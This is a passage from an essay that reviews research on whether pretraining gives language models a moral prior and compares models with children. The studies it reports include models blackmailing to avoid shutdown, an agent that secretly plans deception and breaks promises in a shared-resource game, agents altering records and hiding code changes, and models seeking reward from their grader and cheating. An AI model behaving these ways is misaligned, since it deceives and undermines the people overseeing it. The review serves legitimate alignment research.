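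There is good evidence that base models encode moral norms. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four base models on 2,024 everyday moral judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. When prompted directly, Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than guessing, and the 70-billion-parameter version got about 75 per cent right. They then used a method that needs no human answers. It labels a few claims true or false at random, keeps proposing new labels, and mostly accepts those that make the whole set more predictable to the model and less contradictory. The final labels matched people's judgments at least 81 per cent of the time for every model, which was better than the chatbot versions did when prompted directly.

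Labels that inverted ordinary morality could be just as free of contradictions. The search still ended up close to ordinary morality, presumably because the models could predict those labels more easily. The method worked less well for some kinds of judgment. Mistral 7B improved from 67 to 96 per cent on common-sense morality, but only from 49 to 60 per cent when judging which of two experiences was more pleasant.

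Researchers have also found moral distinctions inside base models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all seven base models it covers internally distinguish language about each of five moral concerns, and that post-training rearranges this structure rather than creating it. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), followed Olmo 3 through 25 stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and survived post-training, but the pattern that controls refusals had only a weak forerunner in the base model. The similarity between the two was at most 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and it did not rise during pretraining. Olmo 3 therefore learned to recognise moral content from pretraining text but learned to decline requests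 mostly in post-training.

### Whether base models cooperate

Games give a rough measure of conduct, which is harder to measure than knowledge. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model in each of seven model families with two later versions, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after preference training or reinforcement learning. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several games against one another. In the public goods game, players keep a unit or put it into a pool that is multiplied and shared equally. In the donation game, a player gives up some of its own payoff to benefit each of two others. In the volunteer game, everyone benefits if just one player gives up some payoff. The joint project succeeds only if enough players join.

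The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices when players could see up to 40 past rounds. In each cell, the first figure is for the version of the game that most favours cooperation, and the second is for the version that least favours it.

| Game | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60 → 57 | 43 → 34 | 42 → 31 |
| Restraint with a shared resource | 68 → 66 | 31 → 27 | 24 → 20 |
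| Donation | 54 → 54 | 16 → 13 | 12 → 9 |
| Volunteer | 81 → 70 | 52 → 42 | 46 → 34 |
| Joint project | 87 → 87 | 81 → 75 | 85 → 76 |

On average, base models cooperate more than half the time and more than the models developers train from them. But they hardly respond to how much good cooperation does. In the donation game, they gave equally often whether the others gained 2.4 times what the gift cost or only 1.1 times. Someone who gave out of concern for others would presumably give more often when the gift did more good. A rate of 54 per cent is also close to what random choice would produce. Chance can't explain the higher rates in some other games, but a habit of picking whichever action sounds more normal might.

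The prompts told players to maximise their long-run points, so post-trained models may have cooperated less because they follow instructions better. If so, they followed this one poorly, earning fewer points on average than base models in the two games where Liu and colleagues compared earnings. Their cooperation also fell more when players could see 40 past rounds instead of two. It dropped by about 8 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the later stage, compared with 1 in base models. Perhaps post-trained models stop cooperating when a partner defects and are slow to start again, so each defection leads to more.

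*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern inside Llama 3 8B. The researchers measured the model's leaning between cooperation and defection at each layer in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The base model's leaning towards cooperation reached about 0.99 and stayed there. In the instruction-tuned version, the last layer shifted the leaning back towards defection.

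These results modestly support the third premise, because training on ordinary text seems to give models a tendency towards cooperative actions. They count against the fourth, which requires that tendency to persist through later training. In the donation game, supervised fine-tuning cut the rate of giving by about three quarters, although developers presumably did not intend to make their models less generous.

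### Adding and removing text about AI

A model that cooperates in a game may still predict that AI systems will behave badly, because people have written a lot about machines that do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's behavior by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same data. They use "alignment prior" to mean how likely a base model is to behave well or badly when prompted to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

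The main test has 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable and one unacceptable action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook.

One model was trained on ordinary text. A second was trained on the same text after the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI in certain ways, which were about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total and showed an AI in situations like those in the article questions. In one model's documents the AI behaved well, and in the other's it behaved badly. The synthetic documents were written as news reports, research papers, lecture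 transcripts, film summaries and fiction. None drew on the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect carries over to unseen cases.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, based on the recipe for Olmo 3. The table shows the percentage of unacceptable choices before and after this training. The post-trained models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

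| Pretraining text | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions and remained after post-training. Since the four models differ mainly in their text, this is much better evidence that text shapes conduct than any comparison between Llama and Gemma. However, the textbook questions are similar to the article questions, since the same model wrote both sets in the same format about the same sorts of danger.

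The model trained on ordinary text made the unacceptable choice 45 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 50 per cent, so this suggests near indifference rather than a preference for misbehaving. The model trained without text about AI matters more for the third premise. It chose the acceptable action 69 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 78 per cent on the other. Most of its training text was about people and the world in general, so ordinary writing may produce a mild prosocial lean that text about AI weakens. But the filter was crude. It removed much harmless technical writing, as well as a podcast transcript that advertised a networking course. The filtered model also scored worse than the ordinary one on a separate test of manipulative and callous traits, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and answered more randomly.

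#### When bad examples help

The documents about badly behaved AI made the base model slightly worse on the article questions and no worse on the textbook ones. But after post-training, the model trained on them made fewer unacceptable choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may help a model represent it clearly, making the conduct easier to remove in post-training.

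Timing also mattered. When the researchers added the bad documents only in midtraining, the base model's rate on the article questions rose to 67 per cent, and it was still 42 per cent after post-training. If models simply imitated whatever AI they read about, that would explain the harm from late exposure but not the benefit from early exposure.

Good documents worked at any stage of training. Even when the researchers added them only in the final billion tokens, half of which were synthetic, the base model made the unacceptable choice about 1 per cent of the time on the article questions. After post-training the rate was 9 per cent, the same as for the model trained with good documents throughout.

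Public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than the documents about the tested situations. This may be because the novels are mostly plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply a fictional companion's loyalty to a decision about its own successor. In either case, the drop to 9 per cent seems to depend on text that closely resembles the test, which ordinary writing seldom does.

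#### Further training

Tice and colleagues also trained the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, to see whether harmless fine-tuning would bring back their earlier tendencies. The models generally stayed where post-training had left them. This experiment is close to the direct test of elasticity, the supposed tendency to spring back to the pretrained state. The model with ordinary text is the most informative case, because post-training had moved it away from its base rate and it did not return. For the model with good documents, the base and post-trained rates were too close to distinguish stability from springing back.

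However, after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently protected them. On the persona account, plenty of text about good AI should have given a villainous persona less weight at the start, making it harder to bring out. Either the documents did not change the relevant personas, or the harmful examples were strong enough to overcome the change.

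### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model similar to the company's o4-mini reasoning model. After standard pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another trained on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or strengthen the documents' effect.

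On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but they differed less than the smaller models had, and all three did better. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

Seven further tests used conversations. One replayed real ChatGPT exchanges in which models had tended to deceive, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. The copies with good and bad documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The copy with good documents did better on the blackmail test but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well on all seven tests as the copy without extra documents. The three copies had similar average scores on tasks where they acted as agents, such as impossible programming problems that test whether a model cheats.

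If both kinds of document help in conversation, the model may be learning that conduct matters in such situations, regardless of how the AI in the story behaves. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment failures more salient, so the model learns good conduct more efficiently during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues give a similar explanation for why early bad examples helped.

#### Why the results differ

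The designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Good or bad documents | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or about 500 million near the end, mixed with other text | About 340 million tokens after pretraining, with no other text |
| Later training | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with some safety examples | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety examples |
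| Tests | Mainly two-choice questions, answered with a letter | The same questions, conversations and agent tasks, with reasoning first |

The two teams' results most likely differ because their tests differed. Both teams found an effect on the questions they shared, and OpenAI mostly found none on tests that were less similar to those questions. The effect in the smaller models was also weaker outside the main test. The good documents hardly changed the base models' scores on five broad personality traits, post-training removed most of the difference in manipulative and callous traits, and the documents did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. So the documents may teach a model what to do in a certain kind of story about AI without changing much else.

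Reinforcement learning probably contributed as well. Scores on nearly all of OpenAI's conversation tests improved during that stage, and on average reinforcement learning affected scores more than the choice of training documents did. A model that reasons before it answers may also rely less on its initial tendency.

The amount of text is a weaker explanation for the difference, because the smaller models responded strongly to 500 million tokens added late. But 340 million tokens may be too little for a larger model already trained on far more. The missing safety training could also matter, since it might have either erased what remained of the effect or linked the good character in the documents to the assistant that answers users. Giving OpenAI's three copies the same safety training and repeating the conversation tests could help separate these explanations.

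### Text about users

Most writing is about people, so what it implies about them might matter more than what it implies about machines. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this by changing how documents described the users of AI systems. They started from 1,625 realistic uses, such as a researcher surveying the literature. In one set of documents, users mainly wanted to help others, and in another they mainly wanted to exploit others, for instance by leaving out contrary evidence to mislead a funder. Two further sets described users pursuing legitimate ambitions or just finishing a task. They call a model's general expectations about its users its social prior.

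They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a finished chat model, on each set separately. The experiment therefore shows how documents can affect a model after post-training, but leaves open whether similar text in pretraining would have the same effect and whether that effect would survive post-training.

In a trust game, the model had 10 dollars and could send any whole-dollar amount to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return some of it. Models trained on text about kind users predicted higher returns from strangers, and sent more, than models trained on text about exploitative users. When the researchers showed the models ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the kind-user models still sent 4.30 dollars on average, while the exploitative-user models sent 8 cents. The exploitative-user models sent 7.19 dollars when a random device with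 the same record would decide the return, so they sent little to the player because they distrusted people, not because the odds were poor.

A bleak view of people apparently also led these models to attribute bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models. Yet these models were more likely than the original model to help with malicious requests.

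#### The shared lake

In the second game, five agents fished a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month doubled, up to that limit, so the agents could keep the lake full if each took 10 tons a month. Five copies of the original model sustained the fishery for the full twelve months in all five runs.

When a model that had read about exploitative users replaced one of the five, none of 15 groups lasted the year, and they survived 3.7 months on average. The replacement took about 23 tons in the first month. In every run, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others, and it later broke its own promises 82 per cent of the time. In one run, it planned to take slightly more than the agreed limit because it could pass off the excess as a mistake. When the replacement had read about kind users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

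Models fine-tuned on the documents about kind users did no better than the original model, however. When all five agents were fine-tuned on them, only 6 of 15 groups lasted the year. Side effects of the fine-tuning may explain some of this, since these models sometimes replied in the wrong format. It is also generous to keep sending money to someone who never returns it, but it isn't obviously good judgment. The experiment is much stronger evidence that text can damage cooperation than that it can improve it.

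#### Ruling out other explanations

Kumar and colleagues checked whether their models had just picked up descriptions of misbehaving assistants. They rewrote the exploitative documents to remove those descriptions, but groups that included one model trained on the rewritten documents still always exhausted the lake. They also fine-tuned a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about bad AI. A third of the groups that included one of these models lasted the year, and the model seldom wrote down plans to deceive. Accounts of misfortunes that were nobody's fault did not produce the same suspicion either, so the text's gloomy tone was not enough to cause it.

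A small amount of text changed what a model stated. When exploitative documents made up 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data, the model endorsed their picture of users 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after ordinary web text. The amount of money it sent did not closely match its stated views. Most of the main results also appeared in a version of Olmo 3.1, but some details differed. For example, in the trust game without any record, Olmo's kind version sent more than the original model and its exploitative version sent less, whereas both versions of Qwen sent more.

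If pretraining works the same way, ordinary text would give a model a prior about people as well as about AI. Nobody has yet changed how the pretraining text portrays people to measure which way that prior leans.

### Whether values have to come early

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) put the desired character into the pretraining text. They used a classifier to find harmful documents, which made up 5.5 per cent of the text by tokens, and added an equal amount of harmless text. Another model then inserted a comment into each of these documents, giving an assistant's first-person view of what it had just read, based on a written set of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens, and about a tenth of all documents received one.

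The main comparison used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of text. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another trained on the same comments only near the end, and a third never trained on them. All three then had the same fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant's replies used the same voice as the comments.

The model trained on the comments from the start followed the principles more closely. It also did better on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the fine-tuning had targeted. In one, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep the drug. Introducing the comments early rather than late lowered the rate of risky choices by about 19 percentage points. The model trained on them from the start also ranked truthfulness and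 justice highest among its values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest.

Late comments worked at least as well as early ones in helping a model resist tricks that get it to comply with harmful requests. This may explain why Tice and colleagues found that late documents were nearly as good as early ones. Their documents described the tested situations almost directly, so the model could learn the right answers late, whereas the drug-trial dilemma requires it to apply a principle to a new situation.

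The advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Early training may matter more as models grow, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

#### Connecting the character to the assistant

When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary assistant replies instead of replies in the character's voice, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. They call the missing step persona binding, in which fine-tuning connects the assistant with the character from pretraining. OpenAI did not design its reasoning training to do this, which could be part of why its documents had so little effect in conversation.

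Another experiment shows that this connection can carry over something learned in pretraining. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular principle, then gave the model prompts that called for it. The model with early comments still cited the principle about a fifth as often as it did when fine-tuned on all the examples. A model pretrained without the comments never cited it. The first model must have learned to cite the principle in pretraining, though this doesn't show that it follows the principle.

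After further training on 60,000 examples about chemistry, all the models did worse on the principles and the dilemmas, but the ones with early comments stayed ahead. Resistance to harmful requests fell sharply in every model. On one set of direct requests, compliance rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in some of the earlier safety data, with 5 per cent as many examples as the chemistry data, prevented most of the damage.

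How long such values last may depend on how much text is used to teach them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent after training on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison is uneven because the documents provided about 27 times as many training tokens. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as much text, which may be why their effect survived.

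### Teaching reasons

Anthropic had a practical reason to look for a prior from pretraining. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that a gap in safety training was the more likely cause. Most of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, so when the model was acting alone with access to email, it fell back on how AI characters in its pretraining text would behave in a dramatic story.

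In one test that offered a chance to sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have improved the character called Claude more than it improved the model's general idea of an AI.

The researchers then tried to change that idea with 14 million tokens of stories about AI characters who followed Anthropic's principles. None of the stories targeted the tests, but they reduced misconduct significantly. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the principles, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, because good stories could help even if bad ones had not caused the problem.

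Fiction worked here, although it had worked poorly for Tice and colleagues. This model was much more capable than theirs, and many of the stories explained why the character acted as it did. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the explanations were necessary, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

#### Actions and explanations

The researchers have better evidence about the effect of including reasons from training on conversations. They first trained on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests, which reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples in which the assistant still resisted but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Since the assistant acted rightly in both sets, the explanations probably caused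 the larger drop.

A third set, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, was even more efficient. It reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent with 3 million tokens, a tenth as many as the first set, although the assistant in the examples never faced a temptation itself. Without the final step of rewriting the advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19 per cent. So the quality of the reasoning mattered more than having a dilemma in the example.

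This may explain the mixed results with documents. A description of an AI doing the right thing in one situation may teach the model only what happens there, while an explanation gives it something it can apply elsewhere. The comments in Synthetic Persona Pretraining also judged what the model had just read, and they improved its choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. But reasons alone are not enough, because the documents from Tice and colleagues explained why the AI had rejected the alternative and still had little effect in OpenAI's conversation tests.

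Models trained on documents about Anthropic's principles kept their advantage through reinforcement learning, but this training rewarded harmless conduct and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's training rewarded success at mathematics and programming. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A later post from Anthropic also describes agents altering records and hiding a code change in simulated workplaces, so success on the blackmail tests does not rule out other kinds of misconduct.

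Reasoning before acting can also lead a model to the wrong choice. Reblitz-Richardson found that thinking about the stakes brought models' choices back towards their own judgment. But in another set of scenarios, following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present, and thinking about the stakes moved Olmo 3 towards following the rule and away from protecting that person. A model that has learned to reason from principles will be prosocial in such cases only if it has also learned when it should set a rule aside.

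## Where the comparison between children and models fails

The right documents, and especially the right reasons, can make a model more likely to behave decently in situations its training did not cover. To that extent, a prior works like a child's predisposition, because both make certain lessons easier to teach. But children have drives that models lack, they take part in social life instead of reading about it, their biases may not come from culture, and nobody designs their rewards. Any of these differences would defeat the comparison if it meant that a prior could not work like a predisposition, but would only limit it if a prior could work that way less reliably or in fewer situations.

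### Innate drives

Children come to moral learning already wanting some things. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how human social instincts work, treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with built-in rewards. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he uses "innate drive" to mean a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that produces reward or punishment. There are probably dozens of these drives, including ones that make pain bad and eating good when one is hungry. People learn to want other things, such as world peace, because thinking of them has come just before a reward. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which summarises his view, the learning part of the brain could learn almost anything, and the mostly hardwired part sets its goals.

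Byrnes thinks two kinds of reward matter most for morality. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see the friend suffer. Approval reward makes it pleasant when people we like or admire think well of us, and painful when they think badly of us. *Social drives 2* (2025) traces norm-following to approval reward. Children pick up the standards of the people they want to impress, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Imagining someone's reaction gives a faint version of the same reward, so people can take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching. This would explain the intrinsic motive to follow norms that Sripada and Stich attribute to everyone.

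A commenter objected that a wish for approval can't explain how people began to punish rule-breakers, because punishment earns approval only if others already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that people get angry at anyone who makes their life worse, such as a sister who insists on sushi when they want pizza. Once everybody knows that anger reveals what a person cares about, getting angry at a dishonest person becomes a way to show that one values honesty. He admits he has not worked out part of this mechanism. The brain circuit he proposes for it is also hypothetical, and researchers have not yet identified some of the cells it requires.

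Pretraining contains nothing like these rewards. The loss on a word depends only on the probability the model gave it, whether the speaker is a torturer or a nurse. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone without social drives watching Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but doesn't come to feel that queuing is the thing to do. Understanding Ahmed's mind doesn't change this, since hunters also think about what their prey wants without coming to share those wants.

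In the formula for reward training, drives correspond to the reward, r, while the prior is π_base. Byrnes has illustrated the difference with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. If its designers had reversed the reward, the same network with the same starting weights would have become very good at losing.

#### Children who understand but don't care

Some children have weak social motives. Psychologists use the term callous-unemotional traits for a lack of guilt, little concern for other people's feelings and shallow emotion. In 2010, Alice Jones, Francesca Happé and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, which include these traits, with autistic boys and a comparison group. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking as well as the comparison group could, but they reported less concern for victims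 of aggression. The autistic boys had trouble working out other people's thoughts but reported ordinary concern. A child can therefore have trouble understanding people without lacking concern for them, and the reverse.

These children may not fully understand the rules, however. James Blair found in the 1990s that children with psychopathic tendencies distinguished moral from conventional violations less sharply than other children, and mentioned the victim's welfare less often. Perhaps caring about victims helps a child notice which rules protect them. But in 2012, when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told adult offenders how many violations of each kind to look for, those with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse at telling the two kinds apart.

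The worry is that a base model resembles children with little sympathy, able to discuss right and wrong fluently but indifferent to both. However, these children still have hunger, boredom and a taste for sweets to act on, while pretraining gives a model no appetites of its own.

#### How a model can do without drives

The best reply comes from Byrnes himself, who points out that people copy what they see others do only if they want to. People are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does, and less likely if someone they despise does. In pretraining, a model that encounters the letter "a" in some context becomes more likely to produce "a" in that context, without wanting anything. It can therefore write like a sympathetic person without having any sympathy. People who act kindly in text also seldom go on to betray someone, so kind behaviour copied from text should mostly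 stay kind.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had approval reward, because they imitate people who have it. He takes no position on whether this will last as models become more powerful. He mainly worries about a future kind of AI that would learn by reinforcement, as brains do, with no human text to imitate.

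Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, argues that human values are largely learned concepts linked by associations in language. On his account, innate rewards guide people strongly when they need food or shelter. Once people have these, the rewards become too sparse to settle most choices, and people fall back on what their culture has taught them they should do. They learn this mostly by learning to predict the speech and behaviour around them, much as a language model does. This would explain why people's values contradict one another and can change after a conversation.

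If Millidge is right, text contains most of the material of human values. But his account, which he calls speculative, still depends on drives. In his account, a concept such as fairness starts to guide a child's behaviour when people praise the child for being fair, or when the child associates it with words that already feel good. He also thinks cultural roles lose their influence when they threaten someone's basic needs.

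*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that a separate motive may be unnecessary, because simulating other people might itself bring a weak desire to give them what they want. The boys Jones and colleagues tested could take another person's perspective without much concern for that person, which is evidence against the hypothesis. But the tests were far simpler than everyday social life, so they do not refute it.

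A model may also not need human motives to behave well. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce, together, safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Human drives are an imperfect standard. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant to witness, which can lead people to look away or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy or not quite a person. The wish for approval leads people to flatter others and dodge blame as well as to be honest.

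Pretraining gives a model no drives, and so no counterpart to a child's distress at another's pain. The comparison therefore fails if a predisposition means a motive. The lack of drives is not an objection if a predisposition means a readiness to learn some rules from little evidence, because a model can have that readiness and fine-tuning can supply the push that a child gets from its drives.

### Observing and taking part

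Children learn many norms within the relationships those norms govern. When a child grabs a toy, the playmate may cry, hit back or leave. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model in pretraining sees a vast number of such exchanges from the outside and starts to act only in post-training. In the paper's view, people develop empathy, trust and reciprocity by taking part in social life rather than by watching it. Pretraining also gives the model a mixture of the viewpoints of everyone who contributed to the text, rather than a viewpoint of its own.

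Aydin and colleagues propose rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single narrator. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, the narrator would say that it is reading the novel today, and it would discuss kindness with its grandfather. Simple definitions of honesty would come before difficult dilemmas in journalism or medicine. Because people could not rewrite that much text, an existing model would do it and pass on its own values. They offer this as an idea to consider and report no experiments.

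Their remedy doesn't fully answer their objection, because a scripted conversation is still text to predict. Nothing the model writes changes what the grandfather says next. Byrnes made a related point about an imaginary AI that learns to predict video of family life. It would learn when other people say they are hungry, but not to say so when it was hungry itself.

Synthetic Persona Pretraining comes closest to testing the proposal. Minder and colleagues inserted an assistant's first-person comments into pretraining text, and the model handled new dilemmas better when the comments were there from the start. This supports giving a model a viewpoint early. But the assistant only judged what it had read and never interacted with anyone, so the experiment gives no evidence that participation matters.

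Even children can often learn a norm just by watching, since three-year-olds can infer one from a single action. Participation may matter more for norms that require them to give something up, which they take years to follow. When playmates refuse to play with a child who won't share, this may help turn the child's knowledge of the rule into a habit of following it.

#### Whether people stay good on their own

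Adults may also need other people to keep them honest. *Alignment is social* describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act for the good of others, and criticises attempts to align AI that consider only individual preferences. If people behave well partly because their neighbours object when they don't, then some of what looks like a person's own values is pressure from others, which a model could not absorb from text, however well it learned.

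In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes presents a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI that was certain nobody could catch it would lack this restraint. The optimist replies that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't catch anyone. The pessimist answers that people do go off the rails when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly humble, but single cases like this can't settle the matter.

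This difference limits the comparison but doesn't invalidate it, because models also act during post-training, and in reinforcement learning their actions have consequences for them. This happens only after they have learned about people from text, whereas children deal with other people long before they can read about them.

Researchers could measure how much participation adds by having one copy of a model play repeated games in which partners stop cooperating with anyone who breaks an agreement. A second copy would only read transcripts of the same games, and both would process the same number of tokens. If the first copy later kept agreements more reliably than the second in unfamiliar situations, reading would be a poor substitute for taking part.

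### Whether pretraining is more like an upbringing

Models learn from text that is already a product of culture. Patel objected to Karpathy that pretraining, unlike evolution, supplies knowledge itself. The same objection applies to values, because the text is full of people praising honesty and condemning theft. Millidge's account also supports the objection, because if children get their values by learning to predict the talk around them, pretraining corresponds to childhood rather than evolution. A base model that needs only a few examples to become honest would then be like a well-brought-up child who settles in quickly at a new school. Its quick progress would be evidence of what it had already learned, not of innate predispositions.

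Heyes's account of norm psychology weakens this objection. She proposes that children acquire the ability to think in terms of rules from their culture, much as they acquire literacy. If she is right, a six-year-old who quickly learns the rules of a new school owes much of that speed to earlier cultural learning. The child's and the model's biases would then have similar origins, which would preserve the comparison, but the child's biases would no longer count as innate.

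Accepting Heyes's account also strengthens the other objections. In her account, the ability develops through interaction with other people and through reward and punishment, and pretraining offers neither. Someone who uses her account to defend the comparison therefore has to explain how training on text alone could build the same ability.

If Sripada and Stich are right instead, and children are born with a mechanism for acquiring norms, the objection still applies. But pretraining is broader than an ordinary upbringing. A Semai child grows up with one people's rules, while a model can be trained on text about the Semai, the Yanomamö, pirates, monks and Victorian governesses. It doesn't become a member of any one of these communities, and developers can fine-tune it to fit many of them. In this respect a base model is more like a newborn than a ten-year-old, although it has learned far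 more than either.

Children also choose whom they learn from. Byrnes argues that they take their standards from people they like and admire, and may do the opposite of what people they despise do. Training a model to predict text gives no extra weight to what admirable people wrote. A view that appears in a million forum posts affects the model more than one that appears in a single wise book, unless developers change the mix of training text.

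Because a base model's prior comes from human culture, its readiness to learn honesty can't show whether a learner without that culture would be ready to learn it too. The prior can still do much of what an innate predisposition does in later learning, because the number of examples needed for fine-tuning depends on what the weights contain, not on how they came to contain it.

### Who chooses the rewards

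A child's drives and learning biases evolved together, so they may fit together. For example, children tend to copy people they admire and also enjoy those people's approval, which makes copying them rewarding. With models, by contrast, developers add rewards of their own choosing to a prior learned from text, and many of those rewards are for passing a test or finishing a task. The fit in children also depends on circumstances. Byrnes warns that human drives have always operated in a human body, at human speed and in a human culture, and might produce quite different behaviour in a machine.

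Byrnes argues that preference training removes rude and incoherent replies but can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that would turn to betrayal given the chance, so the proportions of the two would stay about as pretraining left them. He expects reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to erode the kindness that models get from text, because it selects for success by any means and so should favour deceit wherever deceit succeeds. In 2025 his evidence was partly theoretical and partly reports from heavy users that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

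#### Measuring reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers intend.

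The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each authority wanted, never how AI models responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If both copies followed the grader's preference, the model was seeking reward.

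Changing a model's beliefs about one authority at a time had not revealed which authority it served. For example, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must want that style too. Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method correctly identified which authority each version served on short programming tasks when it put two authorities in open conflict.

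They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Some tests concerned trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the balance between them changed comparatively little during training.

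Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often each snapshot broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
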